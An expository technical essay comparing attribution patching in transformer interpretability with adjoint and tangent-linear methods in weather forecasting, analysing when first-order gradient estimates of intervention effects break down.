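# When First-Order Approximations of Interventions on Neural Networks Break Down

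## Patching, gradient estimates and linearised weather models

Activation patching is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. It is used to find which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher takes an intermediate value from a run on one input, inserts it into a run on another input, lets the rest of the network compute as usual and measures how much the output changes. Large language models have too many parts to patch one by one, so researchers usually estimate the result from a gradient. This shortcut, called attribution patching, treats the network as linear near a single run. Because networks are not linear, the estimate is sometimes badly wrong.

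Weather forecasters have used the same first-order approximation since the 1980s. A forecast model uses nonlinear equations to calculate how the state of the atmosphere changes over time, and forecasters often need to know how a small change in the starting state would alter the result. They estimate this with linearised versions of the model, and they have long experience of where those versions fail.

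### A patch, step by step

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A few of its parts come up repeatedly:

- The residual stream is the vector that the network maintains at each token position, and every layer takes it as input and adds its own output to it.
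- An attention head moves information between positions by adding up vectors from earlier positions, each with its own weight.
- A query is the vector that a head computes at the position receiving the information.
- A key is the vector that the head computes at a possible source position; the dot products of the query with all the keys go through a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights summing to one.
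- An MLP neuron is a single unit that takes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one position and applies a nonlinear function to it.
- Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a layer uses it, so the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the whole stream.

The value that any such part takes on a particular input is an activation.

A widely used example comes from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which applies attribution patching to GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right continuation is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right continuation is "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

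The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores every activation, then runs it on the corrupted prompt but replaces one activation (say, the residual stream at the giver's name, just before layer 5) with its stored clean value. Earlier layers stay as they were, and later layers recompute. The change in the metric relative to the unpatched corrupted run is the exact effect of that component. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information about the giver is. Nanda found it at the giver's name in the early layers and at the last token in the late ones, with a fairly sharp shift around layers 7 and 8.

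Both prompts are English sentences with the same grammar, and both call for a name next, so the computations that establish those facts run alike in the two cases and a patch doesn't change them. Subtracting one logit from the other removes more of what the prompts share. GPT-2 Small still has a fixed bias towards "John" of about one logit, compared with a total logit difference of about three, and this bias cancels only if the researcher also runs the pair with the roles reversed. Matching the prompts this closely also narrows the result to this distinction on this kind of sentence.

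Patches can also go from the corrupted run into the clean one. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, restoring one in the corrupted run recovers the answer, while corrupting one in the clean run leaves the answer unchanged. Inserting clean values therefore tests whether a component is sufficient, and inserting corrupted values tests whether it is necessary.

### Replacing the rerun with a gradient

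Write a for the activation in the run that receives the patch, δ for the perturbation (the change that the patch makes to it), and M for the metric as a function of this one activation, with the input fixed. The exact effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

If M is smooth, a Taylor expansion around a gives

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms,

where ∇M(a) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation and H is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

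Δ̂ = ∇M(a)·δ.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define the error as Δ − Δ̂, the patch's true effect minus the gradient estimate. Its leading part is half the curvature δᵀHδ, the second derivative of the metric along the perturbation. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a head's output has two values, the gradient is (0.5, −2) and the patch changes the output by (0.4, −0.1). The estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 + (−2) × (−0.1) = 0.4 logits. Rerunning the model with the patch would also give 0.4 if the metric were linear in the head's output, but otherwise it could give almost any value.

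The state a is the base point. Nanda inserted clean values into the corrupted run, so he took the gradient at the corrupted run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) patched in the opposite direction in *AtP*, so they took the gradient at the clean run.

The method takes little compute because one backward pass gives the derivatives for every component. Backpropagation starts at the metric and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input, producing the derivative of the metric with respect to each intermediate activation. Attribution patching keeps these derivatives, which training discards once it has the derivatives for the weights. A forward pass on each prompt gives the values of δ, and each score then takes only a multiplication and a sum.

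The estimates are also additive, which exact effects generally are not. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. This additivity holds within a layer but not across a head in layer 7 and another in layer 8, because part of the earlier head's effect may pass through the later one.

Exact patching needs one forward pass per component for each pair of prompts. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so a prompt of 100 tokens has 120,000 combinations of head and position. Nanda counted a backward pass as about two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes in total, fewer by a factor of 30,000. He admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch each head at all positions together and split up only the heads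 that mattered. Grouping of this kind doesn't reduce the number of passes enough when the components are single neurons. Kramár and colleagues calculated that DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per position. Averaging over many prompt pairs multiplies the number of passes further.

Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses. On GPT-2 Small, it tracked the exact effects of head outputs, queries and keys well, but it did badly on large activations such as an entire residual stream. If researchers use it to screen components and then patch only the top-ranked ones exactly, some false positives are tolerable because the exact patches reveal them. False negatives, components with a large exact effect but a small estimate, are missed because they are never patched exactly. According to Zhang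 and Wang, attribution patching has since become a standard step in automated circuit discovery, the search for the small set of components behind a behaviour, so errors in its estimates can lead to errors in published accounts of how models work.

### Tangent-linear and adjoint models

A weather model turns a starting state, consisting of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at every grid point, into a forecast. It does so through a long sequence of time steps. Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, derived both linearised models from this structure with nothing beyond the chain rule. Differentiating each step along a particular forecast, the trajectory, gives one Jacobian matrix per step, L₁ to L_N. The tangent-linear model applies them in order to a small perturbation of the starting state:

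δx(t₁) = L_N … L₂L₁ δx(t₀).

The adjoint model is the transpose of this product. Transposing reverses the order of the factors, so the adjoint begins at the end of the forecast and works towards the start. Its input is the gradient of some scalar measure J of the forecast, such as the mean error over Europe, with respect to the final state. Its output is the gradient of J with respect to the starting state:

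∇J(t₀) = L₁ᵀL₂ᵀ … L_Nᵀ ∇J(t₁).

The product of a perturbation with this gradient, δx·∇J, approximates the difference between nonlinear forecasts with and without the perturbation. The Glossary of Meteorology gives this definition in its *Adjoint sensitivity* entry, and attribution patching uses the same formula with different symbols.

For a given perturbation and a linear J, the tangent-linear and adjoint models give the same estimate. But one tangent-linear run shows how one perturbation changes every part of the forecast, while one adjoint run shows how every possible perturbation changes one measure. In *Tangent linear and adjoint models for variational data assimilation*, a set of training slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Chrust estimates that the adjoint takes two to three times as much computation as the nonlinear code. The adjoint also needs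 the trajectory, which must be stored or recomputed, just as backpropagation needs the activations from the forward pass.

Errico tested an adjoint estimate on a 24-hour forecast of a rapidly deepening cyclone in February 1982. His J was the average vorticity (the local spin of the air) in the lower half of the atmosphere over the storm. One adjoint run gave the sensitivity of J to wind, temperature and moisture at every grid point a day earlier. He then changed the low-level moisture across a 2,000-kilometre square by one gram per kilogram, up or down according to the sign of the sensitivity. The adjoint estimate of the change in J was 1.21 × 10⁻⁵ per second, and rerunning the nonlinear model gave 1.04 × 10⁻⁵, an error of 17%. Errico thought this remarkably accurate for such a large perturbation, given that moisture affects wind mainly through highly nonlinear processes. This is only one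 case, and he warned that the estimate could be much more or less accurate for perturbations of another shape or size.

Forecasters have three main uses for these models, all listed in slides from ECMWF (2020). The largest is data assimilation, which combines new observations with an earlier short forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's system, 4D-Var, searches for the analysis increment, the correction to the starting state that best fits both the observations in a 12-hour window and the earlier forecast, with weights that reflect the expected errors of each. According to *Linearised physics* (Janisková and Lopez, 2023), the tangent-linear model carries a trial increment forward to the time of each observation, and the adjoint carries the remaining misfits back to give the gradient for the next trial.

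In sensitivity analysis, forecasters use the adjoint to trace a forecast error to regions of the starting state, or to choose where an aircraft should take extra measurements. They also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states, to see how uncertain the weather is. They obtain some of those states from singular vectors, the perturbations that grow fastest over a set period under the linearised dynamics.

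All of this depends on perturbations staying small. The AMS Glossary of Meteorology's *Small perturbation* entry defines a perturbation as small if the tangent-linear equations describe its development with acceptable accuracy. According to the glossary's *Tangent linear approximation* entry, the approximation generally holds for two to three days for large weather systems outside the tropics, in models without moist processes. Whether a perturbation is in the linear regime therefore depends on its size and direction, the forecast time, and the accuracy the user needs.

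### Where the correspondence holds and where it fails

Researchers have linked backpropagation with adjoint models before. *Learning earth system models from observations*, an ECMWF publication, treats variational data assimilation and backpropagation as two approximate ways of solving the same kind of inverse problem. None of the works above goes on to match interpretability experiments with forecasting experiments, but the match follows from comparing the formulas.

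In an observing system experiment, forecasters measure what a set of observations contributes by removing it, rerunning the whole system and comparing the forecasts with those of a control run. Cardinali and Prates (2009), in *Forecast sensitivity to observations (FSO) as a diagnostic tool*, note that such experiments must usually cover a few months to give statistically significant results, and each set of observations needs its own experiment. Using the adjoint takes less computation. Cardinali (2013), in *Observation Impact on the Short Range Forecast*, computes the effect of all observations on the 24-hour forecast error as the inner product of a sensitivity gradient with the analysis increment, then divides the total among the individual measurements.

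| Neural network | Weather forecasting | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Forecast measure J | Little in principle |
| Activation difference δ | Analysis increment | The increment can change the whole starting state, δ only one component |
| Backward pass | Adjoint model | Weather centres often simplify the derivative |
| Attribution patching | Adjoint estimate of observation impact | ECMWF adds gradients from two forecasts instead of using one |
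| Activation patching | Observing system experiment | The experiment removes data over many forecast cycles |

The comparison in the last row is the loosest. Activation patching and attribution patching apply the same δ to the same run, so any gap between them is linearisation error. An observing system experiment also changes the weights that the assimilation gives to the remaining observations, and its effects build up from one cycle to the next, so it can differ from the adjoint estimate even if the atmosphere behaves linearly. A closer analogue of the exact effect is a pair of nonlinear forecasts, one from the state before the increment and one from the state after it, which Janisková and Lopez use to judge the tangent-linear model. A trade-off described by Cardinali does carry over to neural networks. The adjoint gives the response of one measure to all perturbations, while the experiment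 gives the response of all measures to one perturbation. Likewise, a patched forward pass yields the full output, from which a researcher can compute any metric, whereas a backward pass covers only one metric.

Another difficulty is that layers differ from time steps. A weather model applies the same physical laws at every step, so it makes sense to ask for how many days a linear forecast stays useful. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. The nearest thing to a forecast length is the number of layers between a patch and the output, but nothing in the mathematics requires the error to grow steadily with that number, so the two-to-three-day rule can't be converted into layers. Abarbanel, Rozdeba and Shirman (2017), in *Machine Learning as Statistical Data Assimilation*, took the opposite view and equated the layer number in a network with time in a physical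 model. That works for their purpose of finding the weights of simple feed-forward networks, and the chain rule is the same in both settings.

A patch also enters in the middle of a computation, whereas an analysis increment alters the state at the start. The assimilation system spreads the increment across neighbouring places and related quantities so that the atmosphere stays physically plausible. A patch overwrites one head or neuron and leaves everything beside it at the values from the other prompt, which may create a combination that no input would produce. Evidence about realistic perturbations in forecasting therefore gives little assurance about patches. The gradient can still be calculated in the same way, since an adjoint can supply derivatives at intermediate steps too.

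Finally, the two fields compute derivatives differently. Automatic differentiation, the software technique behind backpropagation, gives the derivative of a network up to rounding error wherever the network is differentiable. ECMWF instead runs its tangent-linear and adjoint models at lower resolution than the forecast model, with simplified and smoothed versions of processes such as convection and cloud formation. According to ECMWF training material (2025), it does this to reduce computation and avoid nonlinear processes. The difference is more practical than fundamental. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024) reports data assimilation on small test models using only automatic differentiation, without a separately written adjoint. However, published error figures for operational weather models usually combine the error from linearisation with the error from these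 simplifications, so they cannot be used directly to predict the error of attribution patching.

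## How the error grows with the size and direction of a perturbation

The derivatives in attribution patching are exact, so all of its error comes from the metric bending somewhere between the two ends of the patch. To see how much error a bend causes, imagine making the patch gradually. Let t run from 0 to 1, and let m(t) = M(a + tδ) be the metric once a fraction t of the perturbation is in place. The exact effect, m(1) − m(0), equals the average slope of m over the whole path. Attribution patching uses the slope at the start, m′(0) = ∇M(a)·δ, in place of that average. The difference between the two is

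Δ − Δ̂ = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) m″(t) dt.

The factor 1 − t gives more weight to bends near the start, because an early bend changes the slope for the whole rest of the path. If the second derivative kept its starting value δᵀHδ all the way, the integral would be exactly half of it. Any change in the second derivative along the way goes into a remainder, Φ:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

Zhang and Wang show that if the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the patch, then the remainder Φ(δ) satisfies |Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. Doubling a perturbation without changing its direction therefore doubles the first-order estimate, quadruples the curvature term and multiplies the bound on the remainder by eight.

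For an activation with a single value and no terms above second order, the first-order estimate of a perturbation's effect is gδ and the exact effect is gδ + ½hδ², where δ is the perturbation, g the gradient and h the second derivative. The error as a fraction of the estimate is hδ/(2g), so doubling the perturbation doubles the relative error. If g = 2 and h = −1, a perturbation of 0.4 gives an estimate of 0.8 and an exact effect of 0.72, an error of 10%. At 0.8, the estimate is 1.6 and the exact effect is 1.28, an error of 20%. At 4, the estimate is 8 and the exact effect is zero, and beyond that the estimate has the wrong sign. The error term ½hδ² is the same for δ and −δ because δ is squared.

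### Direction

When a patch changes more than one value, the slope and the curvature both depend on the patch's direction. For a perturbation of length s along a unit vector u, the relative error (still without the remainder) is s(uᵀHu)/(2∇M·u). Suppose the metric is x + y + 2xy and the base point is the origin. Moving by (0.5, 0) changes the metric by 0.5, exactly as estimated. Moving by (0.35, 0.35), which is about the same distance, gives an estimate of 0.7 and an exact effect of 0.945. Moving by (0.35, −0.35) gives an estimate of zero and an exact effect of −0.245, so a gradient-based screen would miss it.

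Layer normalisation creates this kind of dependence in most transformers. Nanda worked out that its derivative keeps only the part of a patch that is perpendicular to the residual stream. This is correct for a patch that only lengthens the stream, since normalisation would undo the change, but it gives the wrong estimate when a patch changes the stream's direction by a large angle. Suppose a patch replaces the whole stream, just before the output, with a perpendicular one of equal length, and the logit difference goes from −3 to 3, an exact effect of 6. The estimate is only 3, because the derivative includes the 3 that the new direction adds but not the removal of the −3 that came from the old one. Nanda had expected the approximation to work almost perfectly for patches near the final layer, since little that is nonlinear follows them, but found that layer normalisation was enough to make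 it inaccurate.

A patch perpendicular to the residual stream and a tenth of its length rotates the stream by only about six degrees. The component along the original direction, as a fraction of the stream's total length, then falls by just 0.5%, so this error is negligible for small patches.

### How long weather forecasts stay linear

In the 1990s, forecasters commonly believed that the perturbations in their ensembles evolved roughly linearly for two to three days, the figure given in the glossary. Gilmour, Smith and Buizza (2001) tested that belief in *Linear Regime Duration* with pairs of forecasts from equal and opposite perturbations, all run with the full nonlinear model. If the dynamics were linear, the two perturbations would stay equal and opposite, and their sum would be zero. Curvature pushes both in the same direction, as in the scalar case, which makes the sum nonzero. The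 researchers measured the size of this sum relative to the average size of the two evolved perturbations.

They used 87 European cases with 25 pairs each and 25 American cases with five pairs each. In the European forecasts, the mismatch after 48 hours ranged from 42% to 108% and averaged 70%. In the American forecasts, it averaged 47% after only 24 hours. They concluded that the linear regime often lasted less than a day and never reached two days. This was a problem for ECMWF, which chose its singular vectors for their growth over 48 hours in a linear forecast. By then, the real perturbations no longer followed that forecast.

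Gilmour and colleagues describe the 70% as the error of assuming linear growth, but it is more precisely the error of predicting that one perturbation will be the negative of its twin. If the only nonlinearity is quadratic, the tangent-linear forecast lies halfway between a perturbation and the negative of its twin, so its error is half as large, about 35%. That is still large, and it could be an underestimate, because cubic terms cancel when the twins are added and so don't contribute to the 70%.

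Earlier studies' estimates of how long the linear regime lasts ranged from one day to more than three, partly because the studies used perturbations of different sizes. Gilmour and colleagues also examined a model of a rotating fluid annulus, a laboratory experiment that imitates the large-scale circulation of the atmosphere. They considered the linear approximation acceptable if the mismatch was under 20%. After five time steps, it was acceptable for more than 80% of starting states with the smaller of two perturbations, but for less than 10% with a perturbation ten times larger. After 15 steps, neither perturbation was small enough for the approximation to be acceptable.

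Direction explains another part of the difference between studies. Many of the earlier studies applied random perturbations to simplified models. One of them found good agreement out to 72 hours, but its model left out moist processes and had fixed boundaries that limited growth. By contrast, in the one case where Gilmour and colleagues measured the growth of ECMWF's singular vectors, they became about 12 times larger in 48 hours. Relative error rises roughly with a perturbation's current size, so a perturbation in a fast-growing direction leaves the linear regime sooner than a random one of the same initial size.

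However, the two results are close, and some of the disagreement is only about how much error to accept as linear. Buizza had earlier found a limit of 2 to 2.5 days for singular vectors, requiring the twins' anticorrelation to stay above 0.7. At that value they are about 45 degrees away from being opposite, which corresponds to a mismatch of at least 75%. The European pairs in the 2001 study still had an average correlation of about 0.75 at 48 hours, so they would have met Buizza's criterion.

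The effects of direction and size are also hard to separate in practice. Gilmour and colleagues tried singular vectors selected for growth over 24 hours instead of 48. After 24 hours, the mismatch averaged about 55% for these vectors and less than 40% for the original ones. The two sets grew at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the new directions were more nonlinear, but the new perturbations also started about a quarter larger. By the scalar rule, this alone would raise a 40% mismatch to 50%.

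### Which activations the gradient estimates well

A patch has no forecast time, so only its size, its direction and where it enters the network can vary. Size explains much of the difference Nanda saw between head outputs and the residual stream. He also found that the estimates were good for the outputs of most whole layers but bad for the first MLP layer. That layer seems to extend the token embedding, and there are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so he thought moving smoothly from one token's value to another's was unlikely to be meaningful.

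Zhang and Wang later measured this in several models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They created most of their perturbations by replacing one token in a prompt with a random one, and used the log-probability of the correct next token as the metric. Each range below covers the models' medians.

| Patched activation | Error of the gradient estimate | Error after adding half the curvature |
|---|---|---|
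| Attention head | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| MLP neuron, after its activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| MLP neuron, before its activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer (one model) | 46% | 16% |
| Residual stream | 42–45% | 14% |

The results for heads and residual streams match Nanda's findings. The 46% for MLP layers is worse than his results suggest, possibly because a random token changes more than a swapped name does. When the error is large, the quadratic term is usually the main part of it, as the last column shows.

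Adding the quadratic term to a first-order estimate doesn't always correct it. Zhang and Wang describe a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small that detects repeated names. Its exact effect was 0.77, but attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. The quadratic term, which is half the curvature, added 0.23, leaving 0.36 unaccounted for. On the same kind of name task in Pythia-410M, the patches changed the activations so much that adding the quadratic term raised the average error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47%.

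They estimated L₃, which measures how quickly curvature changes along a patch, by comparing the curvature at the start, middle and end of each head's patch. In GPT-2, the median L₃ fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as one would expect if fewer remaining layers introduce less nonlinearity. In Gemma-2-2B, it stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.0009, apart from spikes in layers 3 and 7. A layer's distance from the output therefore doesn't reliably predict the error across models.

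The same measurements show how much length matters. Gemma's curvature changed more slowly, with a median L₃ about a seventh of GPT-2's, but its median perturbation was 6.6 times as long. Cubing that ratio gives nearly 300, and Gemma's median remainder was about 20 times larger. The cubic limit held for 82% of the combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma. It can fail because three points along one direction can miss where the curvature changes fastest.

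Medians also don't show how uneven the errors are. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. The errors on a single prompt mostly had the same sign, and they recurred from prompt to prompt, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove them. A dominant quadratic term could produce this pattern, since its sign stays the same when a perturbation reverses.

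### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from the network downstream of the patch, and that the patched component's local curvature is a poor predictor of it. For an MLP neuron with input z and activation function f, they compared f″(z) with the second derivative of the metric with respect to z. Across three model families, the metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two quantities was 0.04. Correcting the estimate with ½f″(z)δ² gave an error of more than 750%, far worse than no correction. Their explanation is that most of the path from a neuron to the output is linear, so little of the neuron's curvature carries over to the metric.

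This explanation doesn't work. Write M′ and M″ for the first and second derivatives of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M′ f″(z) + M″ f′(z)².

If the rest of the network were linear, M″ would be zero and the metric's curvature would equal the neuron's curvature, f″(z), multiplied by the downstream gradient M′. The comparison with f″(z) leaves out M′, which differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. This omission could eliminate the correlation and make the correction fail even if all the curvature came from the neuron itself.

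The errors in the table are a better test of the claim. Setting a neuron's input to z + δ has the same effect on the rest of the network as setting its output to f(z + δ). The estimates differ only because the estimate for the input also linearises f. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35% for patches to inputs and 6% for patches to outputs. Most of the error for neuron inputs therefore comes from the neuron's own activation function, contrary to the claim. Taking the gradient at the neuron's output avoids this part of the error without extra computation.

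The claim holds almost by definition for attention heads and the residual stream. A patch to a head's output or to the stream doesn't pass through a nonlinear function where it enters, so any curvature that affects it must be downstream.

### Moving an activation gradually

A gradient and a curvature describe the output's path only near its start, so several researchers have traced the whole path by moving an activation in small steps. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, ran GPT-2 Large on pairs of texts that differed only in the last token. They rotated the residual stream at that token step by step from its value on one text to its value on the other, and recorded how close the output was to each original output. A linear network would give a straight line, and some pairs came close to that. For other pairs, the output barely changed at first, changed abruptly in the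 middle, and then barely changed again.

These flat stretches are called activation plateaus. They were flatter, and the jump between them steeper, when more layers separated the intervention from the measurement. Holding the outputs of the MLP layers fixed eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus, so they are a separate problem from the one described earlier for large patches.

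If a patch crosses from one plateau to another, the gradient at its start misses the jump. Suppose, as an illustration, that the logit difference follows an S-shaped curve along the patch:

m(t) = 6/(1 + e^(−10(t − ½))) − 3.

The exact effect is 5.9, but the slope at the start is 0.4, so attribution patching would estimate the component's effect at about a fifteenth of its real size. Adding half the curvature raises the estimate to 2.4. Using the slope at the other end gives 0.4 again. Using the gradient at the midpoint gives 15.

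There is good evidence that, on a path between two real activations, the output often changes slowly near both ends. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved activations around circles in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. On a circle through two activations from real text, the output changed slowly near each of them, and its speed peaked in between. The output also changed slowly near synthetic activations with similar statistics, but there was generally no peak between them. The height of the peak was enough to tell real pairs from synthetic ones almost perfectly.

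A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into simpler parts, called features. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani and colleagues (2024) found that activations assembled from these features lack the plateaus of real ones. A researcher who checks linearity only on artificial activations could therefore miss nonlinearity around real ones.

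In the first measurements of plateaus, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report: activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, turned early activations of GPT-2 Small in random directions. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved, barely changed until about 40 degrees. Some initial flatness is expected, because KL divergence has its minimum at the starting point and so begins flat in any smooth model, including one whose logits change steadily. The comparison with random starting points, where the divergence rose immediately, is more convincing.

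Janiak and colleagues (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024) found no stable regions in untrained models, and found that the boundaries between regions became sharper with training and with model size. Moving between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates inside the MLP layers changed sign. Most of those sign changes evidently had little effect on the output, so counting them would be a poor way to predict a jump.

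How far an activation can move before the output changes also depends on the direction. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction, but Lee (2024) showed that their random baseline was flawed, because its directions partly contained the original activation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, repeated the test with better controls on six models, keeping the length of the activation constant. By one measure, the most responsive directions had about 70 times the effect of the least responsive.

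They also found that directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, left the plateau sooner than mixtures of two, but this effect was small. They summarised it with an exponent that would be 2 if mixing made no difference and was about 2.3 for concept directions. For two equally sensitive directions, this means an even mixture has to go only about 5% further to leave the plateau.

The large spread between directions matters more for attribution patching. A patch follows the difference between two prompts, and researchers choose those prompts because the model treats them differently, so the patch is likely to point in a fairly sensitive direction. Testing linearity with random perturbations of the same length would then overstate the length of the linear regime for the patches people use. Forecasters had the same problem when comparing random perturbations with singular vectors.

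Plateaus probably account for only part of the error in practice. Most of these experiments moved the entire residual stream at one position, often in an early layer. Changing a single head moves the stream much less and may never reach a boundary. In that case, the gradient and the exact effect are both small and agree well enough. Even for the residual stream, Zhang and Wang removed about two-thirds of the typical error by adding half the curvature, while the same step removes only 36% in the S-shaped example above. Most of their patches must have followed gentler curves than that, so abrupt jumps more likely explain a few extreme underestimates than the usual error.

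## How the choice of metric and base point distorts the estimate

If the metric is curved, a gradient estimate can be wrong even when the model is linear. Take the squared error e(x) = x² and move x from 1 to 0, which changes the error by −1. The gradient at the start is 2, so the first-order estimate is 2 × (−1) = −2, twice the true change. The gradient at the end is 0, so the estimate from there is 0. The average of the two estimates is −1, the true change. Averaging is exact for every quadratic function because the slope of a quadratic changes at a constant rate.

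### Twice the true value in weather forecasting

Forecasters met this problem when they began using adjoints to estimate how much observations improve a forecast. They run one forecast from the background, the state before the new observations go in, and another from the analysis, the state after the analysis increment. The impact of the observations is the difference between the two forecasts' errors, and it is negative if the observations helped. The usual error measure is quadratic:

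e = (x_f − x_v)ᵀC(x_f − x_v).

Here x_f is the forecast, x_v is a later analysis that stands in for the truth, and C is a matrix of weights that converts errors in wind, temperature and pressure into units of energy.

Gelaro, Langland and Todling, in *Recent developments in the use and understanding of adjoint-derived estimates*, describe a test with NASA's GEOS-5 forecasting system that compared adjoint estimates with the actual difference in error between pairs of 24-hour forecasts for each day of July 2005. The observations reduced the error every day, but the first-order estimate, with the gradient taken at the background, was roughly twice the actual reduction. Higher-order estimates were within about 15% of the actual value.

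Trémolet (2007), in *First-order and higher-order approximations of observation impact*, attributed the factor of two to the combination of a quadratic error measure and an analysis near that measure's minimum. A quadratic measure alone isn't enough to cause it. If x moves only from 1 to 0.9, e changes by −0.19 and the estimate is −0.2, which is 5% off.

The analysis can be near a minimum along the direction of the step even when a real 24-hour forecast still contains plenty of error, provided that a longer step in the same direction would not reduce the error further. Suppose the forecast error has two components, 3 and 4, and the observations remove the 3 entirely but leave the 4 unchanged. The squared error falls from 25 to 16, a change of −9, but the first-order estimate is −18. The estimate is double the true change even though the total error has shrunk only from 5 to 4.

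The general case takes one more line of algebra. Let d be the change that the increment makes to the forecast and r the error that remains afterwards. If the forecast model is linear, then

true change = 2dᵀCr − dᵀCd,
first-order estimate = 2dᵀCr − 2dᵀCd.

The estimate is exactly double when dᵀCr = 0, that is, when the remaining error is orthogonal to the correction under C. A well-tuned assimilation system should come close to this on average, since otherwise it could do better by making all its corrections somewhat larger or smaller. A good system should therefore give a factor of about two, however much of the error it removes. If the gradient were taken at the analysis, the estimate would be 2dᵀCr, which is zero in this case, so the same observations would appear to have no effect.

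### Averaging the gradients at both ends

Langland and Baker had already proposed a formula in 2004 that avoids the problem. It uses the gradient at the background, g_b, and the gradient at the analysis, g_a:

δe ≈ ½ δx·(g_b + g_a).

Here δx is the analysis increment. Each gradient requires a forecast from the state where the gradient is taken and an adjoint run back along that forecast, starting from the forecast's own error. If the model is linear and the measure is quadratic, the result is exact, as in the example with x².

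*Adjoint Estimation to Observing System Experiments Outcomes* (Daescu, 2009) explains why this works. The true change in e is the integral of the gradient along the straight line from the background to the analysis, and Langland and Baker's formula is the trapezoidal rule for that integral. The midpoint rule instead uses the gradient halfway along the line, and Simpson's rule weights the gradients at the start, midpoint and end 1:4:1. Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, approximates the same kind of integral with more points.

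In a 2007 paper, Errico derived the formula from a Taylor series and classed it as a third-order estimate. Todling, in *Comparing Two Approaches for Assessing Observation Impact*, lists it as accurate to second order. The labels differ because Errico apparently counts the cubic term the formula contains, while Todling counts only the terms it gets right. Suppose e changes by αs + βs² + γs³ as s goes from 0 to 1, so the true change is α + β + γ. The slope is α at the start and α + 2β + 3γ at the end, and the average of the two is α + β + 1.5γ. The linear and quadratic terms are right, but the cubic term is 1.5 times its true size. The midpoint rule gives 0.75γ for the cubic term, and Simpson's rule gets all three terms right.

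Gelaro and Zhu (2009), in *Examination of observation impacts derived from observing system experiments (OSEs)*, report that the formula's estimate of the total impact is about 85% of the true value, which is similar to the accuracy at other centres. Gelaro and colleagues think the shortfall comes mostly from the adjoint model, which leaves out moist processes that the forecast model includes. If so, most of the original error came from squaring the forecast error, and much less came from the nonlinearity of the atmosphere over 24 hours. The estimate for a single type of observation could be further off than the estimate of the total.

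The correction can distort individual observations' shares when forecasters divide the total among them. Trémolet (2008), in *Computation of observation sensitivity and observation impact in incremental variational data assimilation*, points out that the combined vector is now a set of weights rather than a derivative, and that these weights depend on the increment and therefore on every observation. The formula exaggerates the smaller contribution when two observations push the state in the same direction and one has a much smaller effect. It understates both contributions if the observations push in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Gelaro and colleagues report that this made little apparent difference for large groups of observations and global errors, but add that nobody had shown it to be negligible in general.

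### Metrics for language models

A language model's logits are a linear function of the final residual stream after layer normalisation. A logit difference therefore adds no curvature of its own, but probabilities and metrics calculated from them do. To isolate the metric's effect, suppose only two answers are possible and a patch moves the logit difference L steadily from 4 to 0. The probability of the right answer, p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), falls from 0.98 to 0.5. The table shows the first-order estimates of this change under different metrics, with gradients taken at either end.

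| Metric | Exact change | Gradient at L = 4 | Gradient at L = 0 | Average of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Log-probability | −0.68 | −0.07 | −2.00 | −1.04 |
| Probability | −0.48 | −0.07 | −1.00 | −0.54 |
| KL divergence from the output at L = 4 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.93 | 0.96 |

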